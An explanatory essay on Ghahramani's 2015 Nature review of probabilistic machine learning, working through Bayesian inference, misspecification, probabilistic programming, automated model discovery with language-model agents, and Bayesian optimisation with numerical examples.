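# Zoubin Ghahramani's 2015 Nature review "Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence"

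## What does the review argue, and why should a learning machine represent uncertainty?

*Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* is a review article by Zoubin Ghahramani, professor of information engineering at the University of Cambridge. *Nature* published it in May 2015 (volume 521, pages 452 to 459). Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers use data to improve at a task. The article introduces an approach that gives every unknown quantity a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible value. The same issue carried *Deep learning*, a survey by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton of the layered neural networks that had recently greatly improved speech and image recognition.

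Ghahramani argues that much of learning, and of intelligence more broadly, depends on carefully representing uncertainty with probabilities. He develops this argument through five areas of research: probabilistic programming, or writing a model as a computer program that makes random choices; Bayesian optimisation, a way of choosing each trial when trials are slow or expensive; data compression; the automatic discovery of models from data; and hierarchical modelling, which fits many related models together, such as one per patient. The abstract lists only the first four. Hierarchical modelling has no section of its own in the article and appears in the closing pages.

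Ghahramani limits his argument to problems where "a decision may depend on the amount of uncertainty". For example, a doctor told only that a patient is probably healthy doesn't know whether the risk of illness is 1% or 40%, and might well order further tests in one case but not the other. Ghahramani acknowledges that neural networks were succeeding at speech recognition, image classification and word prediction without explicitly representing uncertainty about their own structure or parameters. He sets those problems aside as pattern recognition with abundant data, and does not claim that a network would label photographs better if it tracked uncertainty. In the last sentence, he makes the bolder prediction that probabilistic modelling will play a central role in ever more powerful AI systems generally, which an argument about selected problems does not by itself support.

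### Learning from two rules

The whole approach follows from two rules of probability, which Ghahramani illustrates with the weather in Cambridge (x) and London (y). The sum rule gives the probability of rain in Cambridge by adding the probabilities of rain there with rain, with cloud, and with sun in London. The product rule gives the probability of x and y together as the probability of x times the probability of y given x, written P(y | x).

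P(x) = Σ P(x, y), adding over all values of y

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The product rule works equally well with x and y swapped. Setting the two versions equal and dividing by P(x) gives Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

To get a theory of learning out of this, Ghahramani puts the observed data D in place of x and a model's unknown parameters θ in place of y. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, such as the slope of a line. Every term also depends on the choice of model, m:

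P(θ | D, m) = P(D | θ, m) P(θ | m) / P(D | m)

Here P(θ | m) is the prior, the probability of each parameter value before seeing the data. P(D | θ, m) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if that value is the true one. Their product, rescaled so that it adds up to 1, is the posterior, P(θ | D, m). Learning is the step from prior to posterior, and when more data arrive the old posterior serves as the new prior. A forecast of new data D′ then takes one more use of the same rules:

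P(D′ | D, m) = ∫ P(D′ | θ, D, m) P(θ | D, m) dθ

Each parameter value θ gives its own forecast, and the integral averages these forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. Averaging over an unknown in this way is called marginalisation. Ordinary training instead finds one good value of θ and forecasts from that alone.

Comparing models means applying Bayes' rule one level up, to m itself. The quantity that matters there is the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the data after averaging over its parameters:

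P(D | m) = ∫ P(D | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ

A coin example shows why this can favour a simple model. Suppose one model has a fair coin, and the other has a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. Ten tosses give five heads, in some particular order. The fair-coin model gives that sequence a probability of 1/1024. The flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best parameter value gives the same probability, but its average over all values is only 1/2772 because most of them fit the sequence badly. The sequence is therefore about 2.7 times as probable under the simple model. With nine heads, the flexible model's average is 1/110, which is about 9 times the fair-coin model's probability. Statisticians call this effect Bayesian Ockham's razor.

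Uncertainty enters such a model at several levels. The lowest is noise in the measurements, such as blur in an image, which the likelihood describes. The next is uncertainty about parameters, such as the coefficients of a regression, which the posterior over θ expresses. A higher level is uncertainty about structure, such as whether to use a linear regression or a neural network, and how many layers a network should have. Probabilities over m express this uncertainty, but only for the models being considered. The levels should be kept separate because more data of the same kind will reduce parameter uncertainty but not the noise.

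### A diagnosis worked through

Ghahramani's example is a rare disease to which one person in 10,000 is genetically predisposed. The disease develops in one in ten people with the predisposition and one in a million people without it. A symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. A genetic marker appears in 80% of people with the predisposition and 1% of people without it.

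The sum rule gives the prior probability of the disease by adding the probability of having it with the predisposition (0.0001 × 0.1) to the probability of having it without the predisposition (0.9999 × 0.000001). The total is 0.000011, or 1.1 in 100,000.

The probability of having both the disease and the symptom is 0.8 × 0.000011, or 0.0000088. The probability of having the symptom without the disease is very nearly 0.01. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a patient with the symptom has the disease is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.00088.

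If a patient has the marker and nothing is known about the symptom, the probability of the predisposition rises from 0.0001 to 0.0079. The probability of disease is then a tenth of that, plus a negligible remainder, or 0.00079.

With both findings, 0.00079 becomes the prior and the symptom is the new evidence. The two terms are now about 0.00064 and 0.00999, so the probability of disease is 0.06. Either finding alone leaves it below 0.001. Each finding multiplies the odds of disease, the symptom by 80 and the marker by about 72.

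That multiplication is valid only because the model assumes that the predisposition affects the symptom only through the disease. If the predisposition also caused the symptom directly, the marker and the symptom would be partly redundant evidence, and 0.06 would be too high. Ghahramani fixes all seven input probabilities for the example, but notes that a machine could learn both the probabilities and the pattern of dependence from patient records.

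### Flexible models and hard sums

Real problems need richer models than this one. A parametric model has a fixed number of parameters, and more data can only change their values. A nonparametric model can become more complex as the amount of data grows. With a Dirichlet process, for instance, the number of communities inferred in a social network can increase with the number of people.

The Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, is the standard nonparametric tool for modelling unknown functions. To model how an organism responds to doses of a chemical, for example, the modeller chooses a kernel instead of assuming a straight line. The kernel sets how strongly the responses at any two doses are correlated, and so whether the curves are smooth, periodic or trending. Measurements then rule out most curves, and those that remain give a mean and an uncertainty at every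 dose. The uncertainty is smaller near the measured doses and larger away from them. Ghahramani also points out a link with neural networks, which turn into Gaussian processes, if some mild conditions hold, as the number of their hidden units grows without limit.

This approach depends on marginalisation, which is often too much computation to do exactly. A model with 100 unknown yes-or-no quantities has 2^100 combinations to add up, about 10^30, and for many models nobody knows an exact method whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. Practitioners therefore use approximations. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability and average over the samples, but they may need a very long run. Variational methods find the closest match to the true posterior within a family of simpler distributions. This turns an integration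 problem into an optimisation problem, but the answer misses whatever the simpler family cannot express. Ghahramani calls computational efficiency the central challenge of the field.

### Must beliefs be probabilities?

Usefulness aside, Ghahramani offers two arguments that a rational machine has to represent its beliefs as probabilities. One comes from the physicist Richard Cox, who set out a few requirements for any numerical scale of belief, such as that belief in a statement should determine belief in its negation, and that belief in two statements together should depend only on belief in one of them and belief in the other given that one. Cox derived the rules of probability from these requirements, up to a relabelling of the scale.

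Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, grants that the two demands are very reasonable for anyone who accepts that a single number can measure belief, but points out that the derivation needs further assumptions. He had earlier constructed a scale of belief on a finite set of possibilities that meets both demands, with smooth and well-behaved functions, yet is not equivalent to a probability. One rigorous proof adds the assumption that conditional beliefs come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1, which no finite set of possibilities can satisfy. Other repairs exist, such as adding endless irrelevant coin tosses to the set. Halpern finds the required assumptions strong and arguably unnatural. The theorem holds once they are added, but it is a weaker foundation than Ghahramani's one-sentence summary suggests.

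The other argument concerns betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a degree of belief as the price an agent will pay for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. An agent that gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will buy both tickets for 1.20 in total. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same example with 0.51 on each side and a sure loss of two cents. Degrees of belief that violate the rules of probability always expose the agent to a Dutch book.

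Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, provisionally accepts the premises of both arguments and finds that very little follows about which model to use. His example is a person who sees photographs of randomly chosen Catholic priests, all of them men, and has to judge whether all 400,000 priests are male. One reasonable prior puts 10% on "all male", 10% on "all female" and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. With this prior, the probability of "all male" is 0.6 after 11 photographs. Another prior treats each priest's sex as a separate coin toss, so the photographs give no information about the remaining priests, however many photographs there are. This second prior is absurd for priests but about right for judging whether all babies born in Brazil last year were male. Both priors are coherent, and nobody could make a Dutch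 book against either.

A Bayesian can reply that the person should hold a mixture of the two models and use the data to decide between them. Davis objects that the person would be building the mixture after the fact, and that this approach makes the model more complicated the less one knows. Bayesians still disagree about how to choose a prior, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses as the problem of the priors.

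Neither argument accounts for the amount of computation required. Davis observes that a general probability model over k statements can need 2^k − 1 separate numbers, which is over a billion for 30 statements. The theorems do not guarantee that a smaller model will work. The rules of probability also give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent agent could have no doubt about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Real machines use the approximations described above, and approximate answers need not be coherent, so the case for them has to rest on how well they perform. Davis calls the practical usefulness of probabilistic models in AI indisputable. He expects that someone who has a well-grounded model will generally do better by following the rules of probability than by manipulating the model's numbers some other way.

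Ghahramani also mentions Bayesian accounts of human and animal behaviour and cites a dispute about them. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) argued that after-the-fact modelling choices undermine the view that the mind is a near-optimal probabilistic reasoner. Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied in *Relevant and Robust*.

### When every model is wrong

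The review makes a claim about overfitting that can be tested directly. A model overfits when its predictions follow quirks of the sample, and fitting infinitely many parameters to finite data should cause this. Ghahramani writes that Bayesian approaches "are not prone to this kind of overfitting" because they average over parameters instead of fitting them.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple case where Bayesian averaging fails. The true relationship in their data is a flat line at zero. A fair coin toss decided whether each data point got a random horizontal position and a noisy height or landed exactly at (0, 0). The models were polynomials with up to 50 terms, all of which assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. That assumption was their only error, and the points at (0, 0) look harmless because they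 sit exactly on the true line. Yet with 100 points, the Bayesian average over all the polynomials produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. It overfitted, though less than the usual best-fit method. In the related main experiments, the average recovered only with much larger samples, and recovery took longer with 100 terms than with 50. When the noise was the same everywhere, standard Bayesian averaging did very well.

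In a smaller example from Grünwald and van Ommen, the model contains only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, while the real coin is fair. Both candidates are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds for the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. An unremarkable 55 heads in 100 tosses therefore produces odds of about a million to one for the 80% coin, even though it is no better than the other candidate.

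Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior respond less strongly to the data. They choose the power by checking how well each candidate value predicts the next data point from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example, this gave a power of about 0.4 and a good fit. They acknowledge that they chose the data "evilly", and that whether similar trouble occurs in real data needs further study. Several standard alternatives, including common forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems on these data, so the result is not a good argument for non-Bayesian statistics. But it does refute Ghahramani's unqualified sentence, which should say that averaging protects against overfitting when the model is roughly right.

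More data do not generally fix a wrong model. As Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, but the effect of a wrong likelihood remains. Under standard conditions, the posterior still narrows around the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, but the width of its intervals no longer matches how much the estimate would vary between repeated samples. A machine's estimate of its uncertainty can therefore be precise but wrong. Raising the likelihood to a chosen power helps, though one power cannot generally correct the intervals for every parameter at once. Flexible models also help, which supports Ghahramani's interest in nonparametrics, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

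### Does uncertainty matter when data are plentiful?

Ghahramani gives two reasons to represent uncertainty even when data are plentiful. Probabilities can seem unnecessary in that case because the posterior of a well-behaved parametric model shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate, close to the value that ordinary fitting would have found.

Ghahramani first argues that nonparametric models have in effect infinitely many parameters, so their capacity to learn should not run out and their predictions should keep improving. This is a good reason to want flexible models but a weaker reason to want probabilities, because a neural network with very many parameters is also flexible. He acknowledges this when he cites a translation network with 384 million parameters.

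His other reason, that many large data sets are really large collections of small ones, is more persuasive. A hospital or an online shop may hold millions of records but only a handful about any one person. Hierarchical modelling gives each person a separate model and links the models through a distribution for the whole population, so that data about other people inform the estimates for each person.

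Suppose a quantity averages 5 across the population, with a variance of 1 between people, and that each measurement of a person adds noise with a variance of 4. Someone's measurements average 9. The best estimate of that person's true value weights each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The population counts for 1/1, and n measurements count for n/4:

estimate = (5 × 1 + 9 × n/4) / (1 + n/4)

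After 2 measurements this gives 6.33, since two noisy readings are weak evidence of such an unusual value. After 50 it gives 8.70. Statisticians call this pull towards the population average shrinkage. The estimate will be too low for the rare person whose true value really is 9 and who has only two readings, but shrinkage lowers the average squared error across the whole population. In practice the population figures are also unknown, and the machine has to learn them from everyone's combined data. Even if those figures were known exactly, the posterior standard deviation for a person with two readings would be 0.82, compared with 1 for somebody with no readings. Adding another million people with two readings each would not reduce this uncertainty.

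## Can the building of statistical models be automated?

The shrinkage estimate for a person with two readings took one line of arithmetic, but only because every distribution in that model was a bell curve. If the instrument sometimes produces wild readings, the formula no longer holds, and somebody has to derive and code an approximate method. Ghahramani calls this the slowest and most error-prone step in modelling and writes that it often takes months. Probabilistic programming automates it, so people only have to write the model. The Automatic Statistician, a system from Ghahramani's group, is designed to choose the model as well.

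### Running a simulator backwards

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that simulates data by making random choices. To learn from real data, the user fixes the program's output to the observed values, and a general inference engine works out how probable each possible set of random choices is given that output. A biologist could write a program in which unmeasured proteins switch genes on and off, fix the gene activity to laboratory measurements, and get a posterior for the proteins. Programs can contain loops, branches and functions that call themselves, so they can express models that are hard or impossible to draw as a finite diagram of variables and arrows.

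Ghahramani's example is a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between hidden states and each state produces a noisy reading. The three states have mean readings of −1, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The system is equally likely to start in any state and produces no reading until its first move. The probability of moving to the first state is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.15, depending on the starting state, which averages to 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.283 and 0.567 for the other two states. The first reading is 0.9, and its likelihood under each state is proportional to exp(−(0.9 − mean)² / (2 × 0.4²)).

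| State's mean reading | Prior | Relative likelihood of 0.9 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.150 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.969 | 0.275 | 0.859 |
| 0 | 0.567 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.141 |

The state with mean 0 was initially twice as probable as the state with mean 1, but 0.9 is more than two standard deviations from 0 and only a quarter of a standard deviation from 1.

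A simple engine can reach the same answer without any model-specific mathematics. It runs the program 10,000 times, and about 1,500, 2,833 and 5,667 of the runs land in the three states. It then weights each run by the likelihood of the reading 0.9 in that run's state, which gives the state with mean 1 about 86% of the total weight. With longer data, a few runs end up with nearly all the weight, because most random runs fit at least one reading badly. The example has 11 positions and so 3^11, or 177,147, possible paths. Better engines discard poor runs after each reading and copy the good ones, a method called sequential Monte Carlo.

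However, no inference engine can repair the model. One later reading in the example is −5, ten standard deviations from the nearest state mean. The posterior still puts nearly all its probability on the state with mean −1, because the program's other states fit the reading even worse.

### Did months become minutes?

The languages of 2015 traded speed against the range of models they could express. Ghahramani lists Stan and Infer.NET among those that restrict the models a user can write and can therefore run inference much faster, and Church and Anglican among those that can express any distribution a computer can calculate. *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) explains that Infer.NET has an efficient algorithm that works for a limited range of models, while Church and Anglican rely on less efficient general-purpose ones. Stan's main algorithm, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,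 uses the slope of the posterior to move quickly between plausible values. This requires continuous unknowns, so a Stan user cannot declare the hidden states above as unknowns and has to write code that sums over them.

Later languages tried to be both general and fast. Pyro, which Uber AI Labs released in 2017, brought deep-learning techniques to general probabilistic programs. Ge, Xu and Ghahramani (2018) presented Turing, a general language with a choice of Monte Carlo methods. In *DynamicPPL* (2020), Tarek, Xu, Ghahramani and colleagues timed Turing against Stan on eight standard models, with 2,000 iterations of the same type of algorithm. Turing was faster on three, including a logistic regression that took 4 seconds against Stan's 61. It was slower on the other five, including a hidden Markov model that took 463 seconds against Stan's 5. They traced the worst gaps to the library that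 computed the slopes, so generality was not the main obstacle there.

For models that suit these tools, the forecast of minutes instead of months has largely come true, in that the user no longer derives or codes an inference method. The user still has to find out whether the automatic answer is right. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (Nussbaumer, Böck and Cito, 2025) illustrates this with a classic model of coaching for a school test. Eight schools each have their own coaching effect, and an unknown number τ sets how much the effects vary between schools. The obvious program takes a few lines and runs without an error message, yet its sampler explores the posterior badly. When τ is near zero the eight effects must be almost equal, and when τ is large they can spread out. The plausible region is therefore shaped like a funnel, and steps that suit its wide end are too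 big for its narrow end.

The fix is to draw eight numbers from a standard bell curve and multiply them by τ, which leaves the model mathematically the same. The user has to rewrite the model to suit the inference engine, and has to understand why this is necessary, even though Ghahramani praised these languages for clearly separating the model from the inference.

Nussbaumer and colleagues then gave 18 people with experience of Bayesian modelling three faulty programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. On their first program, participants could use any existing tool. Those who started with a simple regression fixed 67% of its faults on average, but those who started with either of the two harder programs fixed less than 6%. With a new debugger that displayed warnings while the sampler ran, participants fixed an average of 69% and 75% of the faults in the two harder programs. Participants always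 worked on their first program without the debugger, so practice may explain some of the gain, and only about six people tried each program without it. Even so, less than 6% is very low for a group made up mostly of researchers and students who had taken a course in the subject.

Developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale, since an engine that works on one model may fail on another. Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled *posteriordb*, a set of 120 models with trusted reference answers for testing new algorithms.

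People use these languages mostly to analyse scientific data. *Turing.jl*, a later account of Turing by Fjelde, Xu and colleagues, names economics, epidemiology and biology. The programme of the Stan (2026) users' conference in August included a workshop on how drugs behave in the body and talks on sea lice, microbes, chemical engineering, surveys and tennis. pepy.tech's *pystan* page counted 644,122 downloads of one Python interface to Stan in a 30-day period in 2026. That is a poor measure of how many people use it, because the count includes automated traffic and about 75% of the quarter's downloads were of a single older version. Ghahramani predicted both faster deployment of machine learning systems and a transformation of scientific modelling, and these uses fit the second prediction much better.

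### A statistician built from kernels

The Automatic Statistician takes a series of measurements over time and writes a 5- to 15-page report on the patterns in the data. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014), which Ghahramani co-authored, gives the full design.

The system models the unknown curve with a Gaussian process, so choosing a model means choosing a kernel. It starts from five base kernels, for uncorrelated noise, constants, straight lines, smooth curves and repeating curves. The smooth one is

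k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where σ sets the height of the variation and ℓ the distance over which it persists. With ℓ at one year, values a year apart have a correlation of 0.61 and values three years apart only 0.01. Adding two kernels gives the sum of two independent curves. Multiplying them combines their properties, so that smooth times periodic gives a cycle whose shape slowly changes. A further operation switches from one kernel to another at some date.

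The search begins with noise alone. At each round the system tries adding, multiplying or replacing parts of the current kernel, tunes the numbers in each candidate, keeps the candidate with the best score and repeats. The score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and lower is better:

BIC = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n

Here p(D | M) is the marginal likelihood after averaging over curves, |M| is the number of kernel parameters and n is the number of data points. With 400 points, each extra parameter has to make the data at least 20 times as probable to offset the penalty. The penalty matters because the system fits the kernel parameters instead of averaging over them. When Lloyd and colleagues tried the search without the penalty, the system overfitted.

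To describe a model in English, the system multiplies out the kernel into a sum of products. It then describes each product separately, with one kernel as the noun and the others as modifiers. For airline passenger numbers, one product was smooth × periodic × linear. The system described it in its report as an "approximately periodic function" that repeats every year, "with linearly increasing amplitude".

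Ghahramani reproduces several of these reports. For carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the system found five components. The first, a very smooth rising curve, explains 98.6% of the variation, and a yearly cycle brings the total to 99.9%. The 98.6% is less impressive than it looks, since almost any rising curve would explain most of the variation in such a steadily rising series. The report on solar output from 1610 to 2011 is a better demonstration. Its eight components include a 10.8-year cycle that stops in 1643 and resumes in 1716, and a constant that covers the gap. These closely match the known solar cycle of roughly 11 years and a period of very few sunspots that astronomers date from 1645 to 1715.

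Each report ends by checking the fitted components against the model's own assumptions. In the solar report, these checks found a statistically significant discrepancy in the eighth component, the noise during the quiet period. The checks are a valuable safeguard because the system may have no suitable model to choose from, but they can also raise false alarms. One report page in the review lists 30 check statistics and flags a yearly cycle for a p-value of 0.049, which chance could easily produce among that many statistics.

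To test forecasting, Lloyd and colleagues trained the system and seven other methods on the first 90% of 13 real series and measured the errors on the last 10%. They divided each error by the smallest error any method achieved on that series, so 1 is the best possible score. The system's more accurate version had a median of 1.07. The best rival, another flexible kind of kernel, had 1.54, a single smooth kernel had 2.85 and a straight line had 3.19. On three series, though, the system's error was about three times the smallest, and on another a straight line was the most accurate. They also left out models that predict a series from its own recent values, which are standard in forecasting.

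The design handled only regression, mainly on time series, and experts had to write the list of kernels and the search moves. Exact calculation with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data means about a thousand times the work, and the search had to repeat this calculation for every candidate kernel and every adjustment of its parameters. The search also returned a single model, although Ghahramani wanted such a system to represent uncertainty about the model's structure.

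Saad and colleagues addressed the last of these limits in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019). They treated the model itself as an unknown program. A grammar supplies the prior by assigning a probability to each way of building a program, and a Markov chain samples programs by moving from one to another. They proved that, under stated conditions, the chain converges to the posterior over programs given the data. If 90 out of 100 sampled programs contain a periodic part, the probability that the data have a cycle is about 0.9. They applied the method to time series and to tables with many variables, but people still had to design a modelling language for each kind of data.

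### Language models take over the proposing

A language model that can write code removes the need for a special modelling language. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read plots, to propose statistical models as programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming. PyMC fitted the models, and a second call to a language model criticised the results and suggested what to try next.

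The first experiment compared the language model, restricted to kernels, with the Automatic Statistician on six time series. The language model had a smaller error on three, a larger error on two and the same error on one. N-BEATS, a neural network for forecasting that does not produce a readable model, beat both on four of the six.

In an open-ended test, the language model wrote programs for four well-known datasets, each in three versions, and matched programs by human experts in 9 of the 12 cases. Two of the three versions used simulated data, because the language model might have seen the originals in training. One failure involved counts of peregrine falcons, which fell and then recovered. Told that the data were animal populations, the language model chose a standard growth curve that cannot fall and then rise, so its background knowledge acted like a bad prior. When Li and colleagues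 removed the labels from a simulated version, it chose a flexible polynomial and came close to the expert.

By 2026, automated model building needed much less scaffolding. In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) gave a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 56-line instruction file and let it write, run and revise Stan programs. The agent received the sampler's warnings and a score for its predictions on held-out data. On 500 simulated points with extreme outliers, the score (lower is better) fell from 2.16 for a straight line to 1.23. The process that generated the data would have scored 1.14, and TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, scored 1.25.

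The agent also did some of the debugging that people in the Vienna study had failed at. When it modelled ordinary points and outliers as two groups, the sampler kept swapping the two. The agent noticed the warning and solved the problem by fixing the spread of the outlier group. But it chose each revision by its score on the same held-out data, so it could gradually overfit them, and on one dataset its final model scored slightly better than the true process. Using a marginal likelihood computed from the training data alone would avoid overfitting the held-out data.

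*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) returned to that kind of score and kept more of the 2015 design. The system holds a pool of explicit models, often weights each one in proportion to e^(−BIC/2), and chooses the next experiment where the weighted models disagree most. If even the best model predicts badly, the system gets new candidates from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The check against data, which once filled the last pages of a report, now triggers the search for a better model. This is a practical response to the danger that every candidate is wrong, which Bayes' rule cannot detect by itself. The system drops the hand-written grammar and the greedy search through it. It also drops the fixed rules for translation into English, since, as Dürr points out, a user can ask an agent to explain its model.

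Murphy tested the system on simulated chemical reactions, diabetic patients and nerve cells. For each reaction, the system began with three measurements and chose 22 more, each time setting seven inputs such as temperature and acidity. Across 54 reactions, it needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than a rival that combines a language model with an evolutionary search for equations, though results varied between reactions. After 15 measurements of a reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the system's error was 0.033 and the rival's was 0.750 (below 0.05 counts as a pass), but the system's equation still contained three factors that the true law lacks. On a reaction that follows a simple power law, the rival's error was lower, at 0.018 compared with 0.115.

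The nerve cell experiments give the most direct evidence that representing uncertainty helped. Murphy fitted the same proposed mechanisms to the same experiments, once with random behaviour inside the cell and once without. The random versions predicted much better, with an error of 0.38 on one cell compared with 7.41 for the version without randomness. Both did better than asking the language model to predict the outcomes directly, though Murphy did not match the amount of computation. In the chemistry test, however, the system used probabilities only to choose experiments and rank the laws. Its forecasts came from the top-ranked law with a single fitted set of parameters, without the averaging that Ghahramani's theory calls for.

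## How do probabilities help a machine search and compress?

Murphy's system chose each new experiment where its candidate laws disagreed most. Bayesian optimisation also uses a model's uncertainty to choose trials, but it aims to find the input that maximises an unknown function. Ghahramani's examples of such functions are a drug's effectiveness and the speed of a robot's walk. Each evaluation then requires an experiment or a long computation, so it is worth doing a lot of calculation to choose the next one well.

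### Choosing the next trial

In each round, the machine fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for the function's value at every untested input. An acquisition function turns those two numbers into a score for each candidate input. The machine tests the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to its data and repeats the process until it has used its allotted trials.

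A common choice of score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best value so far, with any result that fails to beat it counted as zero. For a best value f* and a candidate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which is also the probability that the candidate beats the best value.

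Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. A candidate with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.1 has z = 1 and scores 0.1 × 0.8413 + 0.1 × 0.2420 = 0.108. A candidate with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 has z = −0.33 and scores −0.2 × 0.3694 + 0.6 × 0.3774 = 0.153. The machine tries the second candidate because, although it has only a 37% chance of beating the best value, it could beat it by a wide margin. If its standard deviation were 0.4, it would score only 0.079, and the machine would try the first candidate instead.

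Other acquisition functions can rank the candidates differently. Probability of improvement is higher for the first candidate, at 84% against 37%. The upper confidence bound, which is the mean plus κ standard deviations, is higher for the second whenever κ is above 0.6, so the choice depends on the value someone sets for κ. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, prefer expected improvement partly because it has no such parameter to set. However, expected improvement is greedy, meaning that it considers only the gain from the next trial.

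The Gaussian process supplies the means and standard deviations. For example, with the smooth kernel and a length scale of 1, the function might have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere before any trial. If the first trial gives 1.0, the function is almost certainly close to 1.0 at a distance of 0.1, so there is little to gain and the expected improvement is 0.04. At a distance of 3, the first trial gives almost no information, so the mean is back near 0 and the expected improvement is 0.09. At a distance of 1, the mean is 0.61, the standard deviation is 0.80 and the expected improvement is 0.16. The next trial is therefore a moderate distance from the first.

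### From one expert to an open contest

Ghahramani's main example of success is tuning other learning systems, including deep neural networks, for which he cites Snoek and colleagues. Before training a network, someone has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the weights. The unknown function is the network's error on held-out data, and each evaluation requires training the whole network.

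Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to tune nine settings of a three-layer network that classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set. An expert had already tuned the network to a test error of 18%, which matched the best published result for training without altered copies of the images. The best settings from Bayesian optimisation gave an error of 14.98% and included a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's.

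Another experiment by Snoek and colleagues is closer to Ghahramani's theory. The usual practice was to fit the kernel's parameters, but they averaged the acquisition function over the posterior for those parameters instead. Averaging did better than fitting on a standard test function and on a topic model of Wikipedia articles. It matters most when there are only a few trials, because the kernel's length scale is then very uncertain. The choice of kernel also mattered. They found the usual one unrealistically smooth and replaced it with one that allows rougher curves.

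A method that beats one expert on one network might still do no better than a simpler automatic search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports a contest with a better baseline, random search. Each entry had to tune standard learning methods on 60 hidden problems, with 16 rounds of eight simultaneous trials per problem. A score of 0 meant doing no better on average than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known settings every time. The organisers repeated each final run 30 times, or 100 times for the top 20 teams.

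Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. TuRBO, the best of the ready-made packages the organisers supplied, scored 88.9, and 23 teams beat it. TuRBO fits Gaussian processes but searches only a region around the best point so far. The second-best package, pySOT, also searches locally, but it models the function as a single fitted surface with no probability distribution. pySOT did better than three packages that used Gaussian processes in the standard way, and those three did better than packages based on evolutionary search.

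So the contest is strong evidence for modelling the function and weaker evidence for modelling it with probabilities. Turner and colleagues caution that they compared the packages at their default settings, which may not give each package's best performance. Many teams combined several methods. According to *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), such combinations, and entries that learned from earlier problems, tended to beat single optimisers.

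### Cheap trials and many inputs

Bayesian optimisation makes little sense when trials are very quick to run. The contest allowed an optimiser 40 seconds to choose each batch of eight trials. If one trial took a millisecond, a simple method could run 40,000 of them in that time. Each choice also gets slower as results accumulate, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results. Evolutionary methods generally need thousands of trials to be competitive, as Turner and colleagues note, but that is no obstacle when trials are this fast.

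The search is harder when the function has many inputs. For two random points in a box with sides of length 1, each input adds 1/6 to the average squared distance between them. With the smooth kernel and a length scale of 0.5, function values at that distance have a correlation of 0.51 for two inputs and 0.001 for 20. With 20 inputs, then, a trial provides almost no information about most of the box, and the acquisition function can use little beyond the fact that nearly all of the box is unexplored.

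A recent and simple remedy is to assume longer length scales when there are more inputs. If the length scale grows with the square root of the number of inputs, the correlation at 20 inputs is 0.51 again. This assumes that no single input has a very sharp effect, and the search can miss a narrow peak if that is wrong. TuRBO's local search is another remedy, since points in a small region remain correlated, but it reduces the chance of finding a better region elsewhere. The CIFAR-10 test had only nine inputs, so its success does not show that the standard method works with hundreds.

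### Language models as optimisers

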